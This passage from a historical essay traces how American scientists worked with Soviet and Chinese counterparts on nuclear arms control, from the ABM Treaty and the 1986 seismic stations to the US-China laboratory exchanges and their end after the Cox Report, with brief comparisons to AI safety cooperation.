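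By then Richard Nixon had taken over the American ABM programme and wanted 12 sites. He met strong opposition in Congress, where opponents drew on the expertise of influential scientists. According to the National Security Archive, these scientists doubted that such a complex system would work and feared that it would create pressure for more missiles and warheads. Scientists who shared Ruina's view therefore had an audience in Congress as well as in the Soviet Union.

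The two governments signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow in May 1972. It allowed each country to defend its capital and one missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each. (Two years later they cut this to one site each.) A separate interim agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers. The package resembled the fourth choice in Wiesner's paper, though it did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. Kissinger's staff expected critics to object that the treaty left the United States with defences "no one wants" and did nothing about the offensive threat, according to *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972).

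American war plans show that the scientists were right in one respect. The Soviet Union kept its ABM system around Moscow, and the US Air Force kept planning to open a nuclear war with massive strikes on Soviet ABM sites, according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017).

### What changed the Soviet position

Scientists who took part in such talks, or knew those who did, give them much credit. In *Arms Control Physics*, the physicist Frank von Hippel writes that Artsimovich and Millionshchikov helped persuade their government after the 1964 conversations. In *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, published in Physics Today, he reports that a later generation of Soviet scientists wrote to him in the 1980s that American physicists had convinced their senior Soviet colleagues in the late 1960s. This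 account is valuable because it comes from the Soviet side, but the scientists had a reason to play up the American argument's earlier success, because they were reminding the Americans of it when President Reagan wanted a missile shield.

In a draft report of September 1972 on 15 years of Pugwash, Millionshchikov made the largest claim, that several treaties, including the ABM Treaty and the SALT agreement, had resulted from Pugwash proposals. Evangelista's *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023) quotes the report from the Academy's archive. Millionshchikov knew the history at first hand, but he also chaired the Soviet Pugwash committee and was accounting for its work to the Academy's leadership. At the 1967 meeting another Soviet participant, the geochemist Aleksandr Vinogradov, had complained that nobody had put a single Pugwash proposal into effect.

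Evangelista's book covers missile defence as well as the test ban. He concludes that foreign contacts were at times crucial in encouraging moderate Soviet responses over hard-line ones. In 1994, while still writing it, he said that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope, according to conversation notes in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (1994).

The dates make it harder to argue that the scientists' meetings changed Soviet views. At the end of 1967, more than three years after the first meeting, the leading Soviet participants still rejected the central argument. The group did not hold another bilateral meeting until October 1969, when the official talks were about to start. If it changed minds in Moscow, it must have done so largely through letters, visits and Pugwash conferences in between, or its Soviet members must have reconsidered and debated the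 question at home. This is quite possible, since people seldom give up a position in front of generals, but the minutes cannot confirm it.

Government officials were making the same argument. Nazarkin (2021) quotes the memoirs of the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who recalled a lunch on 16 January 1964 with William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency. Foster suggested that both countries renounce large ABM systems and said one would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. Moscow therefore heard the proposal from an American official at about the time of the Udaipur conference. McNamara later made the case to Kosygin in person, and from 1969 Kissinger and Dobrynin used a private channel that left hundreds of documents. Kissinger is a possible link between Doty's group and the treaty, though in the 1967 minutes he speaks mostly about Vietnam. According to the National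 Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, Nixon's advisers valued the treaty as a check on the Soviet nuclear threat.

Cost and the balance of forces explain the timing better than persuasion does. The Spectator (1967) argued that the Soviet Union would always lose a spending contest and would be sensible to seek parity by agreement. Doty told the Moscow meeting that the American force had levelled off at about 2,200 missiles and bombers while the Soviet one was growing fast. A limit signed that year would have locked in the American lead, while one signed a few years later would lock in something closer to equality. Evangelista himself lists parity and the cost of the arms race among the other causes. According to a Cold War paper from the Nautilus Institute (2012), some Western analysts also thought Soviet leaders wanted agreements to hold back American technology.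 Nixon's 12 sites would have given Soviet leaders a reason to limit defences in particular.

Technical failure is harder to treat as a separate explanation, because it was what the scientists were arguing. Soviet engineers could have learned that defences would fail from their own work on the Moscow system, without Ruina's help. But their government kept the system, so it can't have thought it worthless.

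None of these rival explanations depends on the Doty group having had any influence, and no known document shows a Soviet leader changing his mind because of it. But Millionshchikov's fear of being examined like a student suggests how the meetings could have helped. A leader who wanted limits for reasons of cost or parity still needed advisers who could explain why giving up a defence was not a surrender, and several senior Soviet scientists had been hearing and testing that argument since 1964. This seems to me the group's most likely contribution, though it is an inference.

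The evidence that the Americans learned something is firmer. They arrived in 1964 wanting to ban only missile defences, and by 1967 they had accepted the Soviet view that offence and defence should be negotiated together. Wiesner said that American officials were thinking along the same lines, so the meetings were not the only cause here either.

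## Velikhov, Gorbachev and the seismic stations of 1986

Evgeny Velikhov followed Artsimovich and Millionshchikov as the leading Soviet physicist in arms control. He had been a friend of Mikhail Gorbachev since their student days at Moscow State University, according to *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025), an appreciation by four physicists who had worked with him. Neither of his predecessors is known to have had such a connection. Velikhov became a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1978 and advised the party's Central Committee on advanced weapons. He went with Gorbachev to London in 1984. When Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, Velikhov could put an idea to him in person.

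### Velikhov and his American partners

In March 1983 President Reagan called for defences that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", which led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Velikhov responded by forming the Committee of Soviet Scientists for the Defence of Peace Against the Nuclear Threat. His deputies were Roald Sagdeev, who ran the Academy's Space Research Institute, Sergei Kapitsa, a physicist with a weekly television programme, and Andrei Kokoshin, a military historian.

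The committee wrote to the Federation of American Scientists, chaired by Frank von Hippel, and invited its leaders to Moscow that November. The Americans worried that their hosts would use them for propaganda. In an interview in *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019), von Hippel recalls thinking by the end of the first day that he and Velikhov were "on the same side of the table". He did not know how close Velikhov was to power, or even who Gorbachev was. The Soviet scientists may have misjudged him too. Von Hippel suspects that they later chose him to address Gorbachev because his title made him sound like the chairman of all American scientists, though the federation had a few thousand paying members.

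Velikhov had two other American partners, the US National Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC). The Academy had set up a Committee on International Security and Arms Control to advise the government, and from 1982 Velikhov chaired the committee's Soviet counterpart. Von Hippel (2013) thought his own federation could be more freewheeling than that committee. The NRDC was an environmental group with no official role, but it had lawyers, donors and a physicist, Thomas Cochran, who wanted to put seismometers around both countries' nuclear test sites.

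### The agreement of May 1986

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and invited Reagan to do the same. Reagan's officials replied that Moscow had just finished a series of tests, that the United States still needed to test new warheads, and that nobody could be sure the Soviet Union wasn't testing small devices in secret.

Velikhov met von Hippel in Copenhagen that October and suggested that an outside group might check. The 2025 appreciation presents this as an offer from the Soviet government. Von Hippel's earlier accounts make it sound more like Velikhov's own idea, which fits better with the opposition it later met in Moscow.

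Von Hippel found three candidates. An international association of parliamentarians would take part only if the United States joined the moratorium. The US Geological Survey needed the Reagan administration's permission, which seemed unlikely. The NRDC needed no one's permission. On 28 May 1986, Velikhov signed an agreement for the Academy with Adrian DeWind, the NRDC's chairman. TIME's *Public Squabbles, Private Deal* described it as two hastily typed pages. The agreement let each side place three seismic stations near the other's main test site. A further memorandum in July set a one-year recording period, which the parties could extend. American foundations gave the NRDC $1 million within weeks, and it expected to spend $2.4 million in the first year.

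American seismologists set up the first station on 9 July, six weeks after the signing, whereas the black boxes proposed in 1962 were never installed.

The Soviet military strongly opposed the project, according to *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010). Velikhov told von Hippel that several members of the Politburo, the party's ruling body, objected to letting foreigners in while Washington gave nothing in return. After the meeting, Gorbachev wondered whether to continue, and Velikhov said he had answered, "Sorry, boss, they're already there."

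Velikhov's speed may well have made the project awkward to stop, but he also had signatures from the people most able to block it. In the *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), the party's Central Committee approved the stations on 9 July, the day the Americans began work in Kazakhstan. It relied on a memo of 25 June from a group that included the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov. The Central Committee also told the party's propaganda department to publicise the stations on television and in *Pravda*.

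The military got one important condition, that the Americans would switch off their instruments if Soviet testing resumed. The July memorandum accommodated this by stating that the joint research did not need recordings of nuclear tests.

### What the instruments measured

The three stations stood at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, all within about 200 kilometres of the Semipalatinsk test site. The Americans began with portable seismometers on the surface. Soviet crews then drilled boreholes 70 to 100 metres into granite, where there is less noise from wind and human activity. Berger, Brune and colleagues (1987), in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, a paper by American and Soviet scientists, set out what they wanted to learn:

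- how much the ground shakes when nothing is happening, since this determines the smallest event a station can pick out;
- which kinds of seismic wave travel well through the region;
- how quickly the rock absorbs them.

The amount of seismic energy that rock absorbed mattered politically because a 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and American officials had accused Moscow of exceeding the limit. If each country exploded 100 kilotons and the rock under Kazakhstan absorbed less of the wave than the rock under Nevada, the Soviet test would look larger on distant instruments. An analyst using the Nevada scale might read it as 200 kilotons and report a violation that never happened. Several researchers already suspected such a difference, and the new stations let them measure the waves close to the site.

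A station's ability to detect small tests depends partly on the frequencies it records. On 21 July the Karkaralinsk station recorded a magnitude 4.6 event 626 kilometres away, with a clear signal up to at least 30 cycles a second, the limit of the equipment. Von Hippel had shown Gorbachev why high frequencies mattered at a scientists' meeting in Moscow that month. He brought a 1979 recording from Norway, made during a magnitude 5.8 earthquake near the Aleutian Islands. The earthquake hid everything else at low frequencies, but at slightly higher ones its signal faded and another appeared, from a blast of about 500 tons at Semipalatinsk, 4,000 kilometres from the instruments. He called the blast chemical in one account and nuclear in another. The recording weakened the argument that a country could hide a test by waiting for an earthquake.

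But it also shows that the new stations weren't strictly necessary for detecting a half-kiloton explosion, since instruments in Norway had already done it. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) predicted that the boreholes would detect much smaller explosions at the test site, of a few tons, though the NRDC wrote this before anyone had installed the equipment. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, cautioned in 1988 that every network has some threshold below which it cannot monitor with high confidence. Under any complete ban, some very small tests might therefore escape notice.

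The Americans never got to check the stations against Soviet nuclear tests. The first seismograms showed earthquakes and no explosions, as expected during a moratorium. When Gorbachev ended it in February 1987, the Americans were ordered to shut down the stations for at least three days. The same thing happened before each Soviet test that spring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Atomic Test Expected Soon*, and an NRDC lawyer, Jacob Scherr, began predicting tests from the orders. In September 1987 the two teams set off three large chemical explosions to check the stations' sensitivity. Nobody could verify a ban with instruments that the host could switch off, but the project could measure the local rock and show that Soviet officials would accept foreign instruments at all.

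### How Washington reacted

The Reagan administration disliked the project, and Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, publicly criticised it. When Soviet seismologists applied for visas to choose sites around the Nevada test site, officials said the seismologists could visit the proposed locations only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX. This was the administration's preferred method for measuring large explosions, and it used a cable buried near the bomb, which the shock wave crushed as it spread. The Soviet side declined, and the seismologists came without visiting the sites. The NRDC still reported "quiet encouragement" from some officials.

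Congress was more receptive. On 8 August 1986 Representative Edward Markey held up the stations' first seismogram in the House, and that day the House voted to withhold money for a year from nuclear tests above one kiloton. It was the first binding test moratorium the House had adopted. House and Senate negotiators dropped the provision a few days before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik, Iceland, that October.

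Von Hippel argues that pressure kept building until Congress forced a halt to American testing in 1992, which helped make the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 possible. The project may well have helped, since it weakened the claim that Moscow would never accept monitoring on its soil. But the Soviet Union had held its last test in October 1990 and no longer existed by the 1992 vote, so Congress had strong reasons to stop that were unrelated to the monitoring in Kazakhstan.

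### What Chernobyl changed

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, a month before the agreement. Velikhov came to the May meeting from the accident site, where he had received a large dose of radiation, partly while in a helicopter hovering over the reactor. The dates don't fit well with the idea that the accident opened Soviet territory to foreign instruments, since Gorbachev had begun the moratorium nine months before the explosion and Velikhov had suggested outside monitors the previous October.

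The Chernobyl accident may have made secrecy harder to defend, and Velikhov's work there is unlikely to have hurt his standing. But the Central Committee's resolution does not mention Chernobyl, and the hardliners still objected. At most, the accident seems to have sped up something already under way.

### Joint experiments, 1988 and 1989

In 1987 specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to resolve the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit. The United States wanted to use CORRTEX and the Soviet Union wanted seismic measurement, and in December the two governments agreed to try both on the same explosions. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported that each country would set off a test of between 100 and 150 kilotons and let the other measure it. The Joint Verification Experiment took place in Nevada in August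 1988 and at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

Russian writers give the NRDC project much of the credit for the progress in these talks. Amramina and Pilipenko, in *Советско-американский проект*, say that it showed both governments that seismic methods worked, helped clear Moscow of the charge that it had exceeded the limit, and got stalled negotiations moving. Reagan, in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988), called the experiment an American initiative that had proved the worth of CORRTEX. His claim was fair, because he had first invited Soviet experts to see CORRTEX in April 1986, before the NRDC signed anything. The private project probably made it easier for Soviet officials to admit Americans to Semipalatinsk, but Washington largely set the agenda for the official experiment.

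The scientists took more of the initiative in the Black Sea experiment. Moscow wanted the treaty on strategic weapons, later called START, to limit nuclear cruise missiles on ships. American negotiators objected that nobody could distinguish a nuclear cruise missile from a conventional one. On 5 July 1989, off Yalta, Velikhov let Cochran's team take a radiation detector aboard the cruiser *Slava*, which was carrying one nuclear missile.

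The Americans placed the detector on the launch tube and identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239 from their gamma rays. A neutron counter on a passing Soviet helicopter recorded a signal eight standard deviations above the background at 30 metres, far too strong to be chance. Detection was easy because the launcher was unshielded and stood on the open deck. Soviet officials had rehearsed the visit for weeks because they feared the Americans might learn too much about the warhead's design, but the gamma-ray measurements revealed little about it.

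The American government had opposed the experiment, according to Cochran (1989), who suspected that officials feared the results would weaken their position in the talks. START contained no verified limit on these missiles, but the United States accepted a separate political commitment to deploy no more than 880.

Some of the trust between the American and Soviet scientists came before the joint measurements, since von Hippel already trusted Velikhov in 1983. Kokoshin, whom von Hippel had suspected of reporting to the intelligence services, told him that he came to admire Velikhov for taking risks such as the test-site project. Joint measurement is often described as a way to build trust, and AI safety institutes that test models together hope for something similar. In this case, the measurements were more useful to people who had never met Velikhov. A congressman could hold up a seismogram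 without deciding whether the Soviet hosts were sincere. In the Los Angeles Times' *UC San Diego Seismologists*, one of the San Diego seismologists said he strongly suspected Moscow had motives besides science but still thought the experiments worthwhile.

The clearest change was in attitudes towards Soviet compliance, and it came after years of official work. Van der Vink and Paine found that these attitudes had changed by the end of the test-limit negotiations of 1982 to 1990. They also accuse opponents of a test ban of exaggerating the uncertainty in American monitoring, so better measurements could not have satisfied everyone.

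### Separating missiles from space defences

The most consequential decision, whether to cut missiles without limits on SDI, did not depend on instruments. The Soviet Union had refused deep cuts unless Reagan accepted such limits, and the Reykjavik summit failed over this condition. Velikhov's committee had been working since 1983 on ideas that could resolve this impasse. Richard Garwin, an American physicist, had explained to its members how cheap decoys could confuse a space defence and how vulnerable its orbiting laser stations would be. In 1984 Sagdeev and Kokoshin's group proposed an "asymmetric response", in which the Soviet Union would not copy SDI because defeating such a system would cost much less than building one. Moscow could therefore cut its missiles first and respond to the defences if they ever worked.

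In February 1987 Velikhov organised a large international forum in Moscow. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident, who had just returned from internal exile, urged the leadership there to drop the condition, calling space weapons a "Maginot Line in space". Three days earlier he had invited von Hippel and his colleague Jeremy Stone to his own flat, which the KGB had bugged, and tried out the argument on them. The head of the KGB sent Gorbachev a transcript, and someone, presumably Gorbachev, underlined passages, mostly facts about the balance of forces.

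Two weeks after the forum, the Soviet leadership endorsed Sakharov's position, according to Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*. That December Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all 2,611 of the two countries' land-based nuclear missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

In the record of the Politburo's discussion, published by the National Security Archive, Gorbachev gives a different kind of reason, that "untying the package" would make the biggest impression on world opinion. He had also told Senator Edward Kennedy a year earlier that an agreement on intermediate missiles was possible without progress elsewhere, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. Even the scientists' role is disputed. Von Hippel and colleagues say that Velikhov had been giving Gorbachev the same advice as Sakharov.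 Sakharov himself, in TIME's *Of Arms and Reforms*, recalled that Velikhov and Kokoshin argued at length against some of his ideas at the forum. Perhaps Velikhov defended the official position in public while advising against it in private, or perhaps he and Sakharov disagreed about something else.

### Whether it needed Gorbachev

Much of this supports the objection that the scientists succeeded only because a leader already wanted arms control. Velikhov also had influence under Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko, according to Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025). His committee had its American partners and its case against SDI by 1984, but Soviet policy did not change until Gorbachev took over. The American half of the project also supports this objection, since the White House had the same seismograms as Congress and continued nuclear testing.

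Gorbachev was willing, but he faced resistance from the military and the Politburo, and even Velikhov lost some of these arguments. In February 1987 Velikhov proposed inviting Americans to Sary Shagan, a test range where the Pentagon claimed the Soviet Union had lasers able to attack satellites. The Central Committee refused within a week, after its staff warned that visitors would see how old the equipment was. Two years later he got the Americans in, and they found lasers so weak that an American weapons expert called them "toys" after seeing the photographs.

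Gorbachev also knew little about the technical side. Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, describes a leader who felt a moral revulsion against nuclear weapons but had little wish to learn how they worked. He could want disarmament without knowing what to propose, or how to answer a general who called it dangerous. Velikhov could supply the answer, and he knew Americans who could be in Kazakhstan within weeks. Without him, Gorbachev would probably still have sought an agreement on missiles, but it is much harder to see how American seismologists would have reached Semipalatinsk in 1986.

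## Nuclear scientists of the United States and China, 1957–1999

Velikhov's committee could build on contacts between American and Soviet scientists that went back to the first Pugwash conference. The physicist Zhou Peiyuan attended that conference from China, but regular contact between Chinese and American nuclear scientists began only in the 1970s. Their only joint laboratory programme lasted about four years.

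### From Pugwash to the National Academy

Senior officials of the Chinese Communist Party chose the scientists who went to Pugwash, shaped what they said and set their goals, according to *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences*, which draws on Chinese archives. The officials wanted to win over sympathetic foreigners and show solidarity with the Soviet Union. Showing solidarity made less sense once Moscow and Beijing fell out at the end of the 1950s, and Chinese scientists stayed away from about 1960 until the mid-1980s. China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967. Its scientists were therefore absent from Pugwash both as China became a nuclear power and while Americans and Soviets argued there about missile defences, including the American system meant mainly to defend against China.

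In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, recounts how contact resumed. The US National Academy of Sciences had been trying to restart exchanges since 1963, but Beijing preferred groups that criticised American nuclear policy, such as the Federation of American Scientists. President Nixon's visit in 1972 changed this, and over the next five years about five delegations a year travelled in each direction.

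Some personal ties were older. On a visit to Beijing in 1971, Chen Ning Yang, a Nobel Prize-winning Chinese American physicist, asked to meet Deng Jiaxian, a designer of China's bomb. According to the American Physical Society, the request apparently eased the political pressure on Deng during the Cultural Revolution. Back in the United States, Yang reported to Nixon's science adviser.

Talks on arms control came later. The Academy's Committee on International Security and Arms Control had met Velikhov's group through the 1980s, and its chairman, the Stanford physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, wanted similar talks with China, which had not yet joined any international nuclear arms control agreement. Frank Press, the Academy's president, arranged them with the physicist Zhou Guangzhao in the late 1980s, according to *Controlled Exchanges* (2019). Chinese weapons scientists took part through the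 Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control. Others met foreigners at seminars in Beijing run by ISODARCO, the Italian Pugwash group's disarmament school, which lists a researcher from China's nuclear test institute and a fellow of its National Defence University among the participants.

### Yang Fujia's invitations

A separate channel led directly to the weapons laboratories. Yang Fujia, a nuclear physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, had worked in Copenhagen in the 1960s alongside an American who later joined Los Alamos. Yang visited Los Alamos in 1978. In 1982 he arranged for its former director, Harold Agnew, to visit Lop Nur, the Chinese nuclear test site. Agnew was the first Westerner to go there. He walked through the tunnels and took home pieces of rock for his old colleagues to analyse.

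In 1990 Yang arranged for five more Americans to visit the site. Two were weapons scientists and three worked in intelligence analysis, as their hosts knew. What such visitors learned about the geology and depth of the tunnels later helped Washington estimate the yields of Chinese tests more precisely, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). The American seismologists had sought similar information in Kazakhstan.

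Hecker thinks the Chinese accepted this because they wanted knowledge that would stay useful longer than weapon designs, namely how American laboratories recruited people, ran research and tied experiments to computer models. The Americans did not fully understand who they were dealing with. Yang seemed to be an academic with remarkable connections, and only an obituary in 2022 made it widely known that he had worked at Lop Nur and taken part in a nuclear test in 1984.

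### The laboratory programme

Hecker first went to China in March 1994, just over two years after the Soviet Union collapsed. His laboratory was helping Russian institutes guard their plutonium and uranium, and he wanted to know whether China had a similar problem. At the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian centre near Beijing, he found that security for nuclear materials was lax or absent.

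That October Hecker took four colleagues to Mianyang in Sichuan, the main site of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. The hosts talked frankly, even about the suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989. They told the Americans that China needed a few more nuclear tests before a test ban came into force. Nobody lied to Hecker, but the hosts do not seem to have mentioned that China was carrying out a test that same week, on 7 October, at Lop Nur. He learned of it later.

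The State Department had approved contacts between the laboratories in July. Prindle (1998), who managed China projects at Sandia National Laboratories, describes the arrangement from the American side in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*. Scientists from Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore worked mainly with the Academy of Engineering Physics, and the civilian institute also took part. No officials took part in the exchanges, but representatives of six American government bodies supervised them. COSTIND, the Chinese military's commission for defence science, gave final approval for China. Each country paid its own costs, whereas Washington had sent money to the Russian institutes.

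Hecker had recommended starting with basic science, which he considered the best way to build trust, and adding nuclear weapons safety, but the State Department kept to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear materials. Hecker says the American laboratories lost the close ties they had formed with Chinese weapons researchers because they could not follow up the scientific subjects discussed in Mianyang.

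Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. The largest project was a demonstration at the civilian institute in June 1998 of how to protect and account for nuclear material. An employee who steals a few grams at a time may never set off an alarm at the gate, so a plant needs to measure its material as well as guard its exits. Instruments outside a sealed container can estimate the amount of plutonium or uranium inside from the radiation it gives off. Software then compares the estimate with the plant's records, and staff have to explain any difference. The Chinese supplied a vault-like room, real nuclear material and the measuring instruments. The Americans supplied security sensors, the computer that displayed alarms and controlled entry, and the accounting software.

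An earlier workshop, in August 1997, covered export controls. Eighteen scientists travelled 28 hours from Mianyang to hear how American weapons laboratories help their government decide which goods to restrict. China issued new rules on nuclear exports that week, so the workshop can't have inspired them, but the scientists wanted to help apply them. An Academy representative said that "the government has to listen to us" because Academy staff knew which technologies were critical.

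### What China learned about verification

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. When negotiations began in 1994, it differed from the United States on the treaty's scope, an exception for peaceful explosions, and verification, including inspections, according to Medeiros (2001). The laboratory programme's joint projects started after China had signed, so they cannot explain how these differences narrowed. In March 1994, before the programme existed, a vice president of the Academy of Engineering Physics told Hecker that China would certainly sign once it had finished its tests.

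The programme contributed more to carrying out the treaty. Chinese weapons scientists had at most a decade of limited work on arms control, while the United States had built and run monitoring systems for more than thirty years. In 1997 Livermore and Los Alamos began an atmospheric modelling project with the institute in Beijing that does theoretical work for China's warhead designers. When a monitoring station picks up radioactive particles, analysts use weather records to work out where the release happened and how large it was. The two sides planned to run their methods on the same sample problems, using Chinese weather data, and compare the results.

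The two governments' scientists had also agreed in principle to analyse data from the treaty's monitoring network together, and were discussing simulated inspections. The programme stopped before these plans got far.

A seismic project failed even earlier. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of the tremors from mining, so that analysts would not mistake a mine blast for a nuclear test. The Academy of Engineering Physics said this was outside its work. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run China's nuclear tests, refused because the data might reveal the yields of past tests. By 1997 the same institute had the main responsibility for verifying the test ban in China, but as of June 1998 COSTIND had not allowed it to join the programme. The Americans were therefore discussing test-ban verification mostly with scientists outside the institute that would do it.

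The strongest effect on Chinese practice was in safeguards, the system for accounting for civilian nuclear material. This effect came from older contacts, as American laboratories had trained Chinese specialists since 1984, after China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency. By July 1994 five Chinese scientists had completed long visits, and Hecker says they laid the foundation of China's safeguards system.

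### Reaching the leadership

Neither Hecker nor Prindle describes a Chinese scientist who could take an arms control idea straight to the country's leader, as Velikhov could with Gorbachev. Yang Fujia came closest among the Americans' contacts, since he could open the country's most secret sites, but his documented influence was within the weapons establishment. When he handed Hecker's 1994 visit over to Hu Side, the new head of the Academy of Engineering Physics, he advised Hecker to come either as a scientist and deal with Hu, or as an official and deal with COSTIND, with "No mixing". Velikhov had combined the scientific and official roles in 1986.

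The Academy's director could approve foreign visits and agreements with foreign institutes without asking his superiors, provided that no foreign officials were involved. But decisions about arms control belonged to the Central Military Commission, the party's top military body, which the weapons scientists reached through COSTIND. Prindle adds that the government took scientific advice ad hoc, depending on personal connections.

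Chinese leaders did listen to scientists on other subjects. In 1972 Premier Zhou Enlai restarted basic research after several of the country's most prominent scientists petitioned him, and Chen Ning Yang persuaded him to set up a programme in high-energy physics. Both were requests about science policy that the leadership could grant at little risk. A Chinese scientist may have had Velikhov's kind of access on nuclear weapons without outsiders knowing, since Yang Fujia's role stayed obscure for so long.

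American scientists in contact with China had better access to their own government, at least for a time. Frank Press was President Carter's science adviser when he led a delegation to Beijing in 1978. George Keyworth, who took over the Los Alamos contact with Yang Fujia from Agnew, became Reagan's science adviser in 1981 and made an official visit to China in 1983.

### Why the harder techniques stayed at home

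Jeffrey Ding found that sharing complex safety techniques takes more trust and closer technical contact than sharing simple ones, which helps to explain what the laboratories could share. Hatz treats this as a lesson for AI safety, including for a possible AI equivalent of permissive action links, the coded locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation.

The Chinese programme fits the pattern. The two sides could install alarm sensors and accounting software in the same room because these reveal nothing about a warhead. The programme never covered weapons safety, although Hecker's team concluded in 1994 that Chinese warheads were probably not "one-point safe", meaning that an accident that set off the conventional explosive at a single point might cause a nuclear explosion. Helping to fix this would probably have required designers from both countries to discuss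 the internal layout of a warhead.

But the obstacle seems to have been American officials rather than distrust among the scientists. Chinese specialists asked Agnew for help with the coded locks when he visited Lop Nur, and he carried the request to Washington. The Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade it. In 1994 Hecker's hosts raised weapons safety and he recommended cooperation on it, but the State Department left it out. Ding's condition therefore seems to apply to officials as much as to experts, because officials decide what the experts may discuss. China went ahead without American cooperation, and claimed that its test of 29 July 1996 used explosives much harder to set off by accident.

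RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a cautious lesson from the coded locks, which the United States did discuss with the Soviet Union. It argues that earlier contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. It also suggests that discussing incident reporting and methods for managing risk may be less likely to strengthen a rival's AI. These subjects would also require less of the trust that Ding describes, but they would not address the harder safety problems.

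### The Cox Report

In 1998 the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. That October the committee turned to the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, the warhead on American submarine missiles. The committee's classified report concluded in January 1999 that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads.

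On 6 March *The New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a Chinese American scientist there. Prosecutors had him held in solitary confinement but never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge released him with an apology. Hecker considers Lee's security violations egregious, but says nobody has ever proved the allegations of Chinese spying at the laboratory.

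Hecker ran the laboratory for much of this period, so he is not a neutral judge. The most useful independent assessment came from a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which reported to the director of central intelligence in April 1999. It found that China had obtained classified information through espionage, which had probably sped up its weapons development. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It did not blame the exchanges, and pointed to their possible value for safety and nonproliferation.

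The Cox committee suggested that Chinese and American weapons scientists had met without proper controls. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* argues that elaborate controls were in place from the start, and that the benefits to American security were just beginning when the programme stopped. The claim about controls is easy to believe, since Hecker's main complaint was that officials had controlled the programme too tightly. The supervision kept secrets out of the meetings, but it did not protect the programme politically, because the public was arguing about whether China had stolen anything, and few people distinguished visiting physicists from spies.

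Both countries ended the exchanges. Congress and American agencies discouraged contact, and the Chinese government broke off all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. The accusations had also hurt the Chinese scientists at home, where many people believed that the country's celebrated weapons pioneers had copied their bombs. Some of the pioneers felt that even their families believed it.

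When the Bush administration tried to resume the programme, General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw Chinese weapons research, asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, could get his colleagues to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". He tried several times in 2005 and 2006, then told Hecker that the Chinese would have to get over it, but they did not.

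### What survived

The talks between the two countries' academies continued, because they did not involve the Energy Department's laboratories. Meetings that John Lewis, a Stanford political scientist, held with Chinese institutes also continued. After moving to Stanford in 2005, Hecker could work with Hu Side again. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a programme of technical work at Stanford from 2014 to 2020, mostly on nuclear and radiological terrorism.

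Cooperation on protecting materials moved to the civilian side. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories and Chinese agencies improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive sources. A joint training centre for nuclear security opened outside Beijing in 2016. The weapons designers mostly stayed away, and the Americans could not tell how much the new security practices had reached military sites. In 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang proposed resuming laboratory exchanges with "less sensitive activities", according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014), but the original programme never returned. Chinese weapons scientists had been working with their Russian counterparts since about 1992 and still were in 2020.

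Official American and Chinese engagement on nuclear security has since broken down as well. On 28 and 29 July 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, held a Track II dialogue with two Chinese organisations at the training centre. NTI (2026) describes the dialogue as a way to keep experts talking.

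## The International Dialogues on AI Safety

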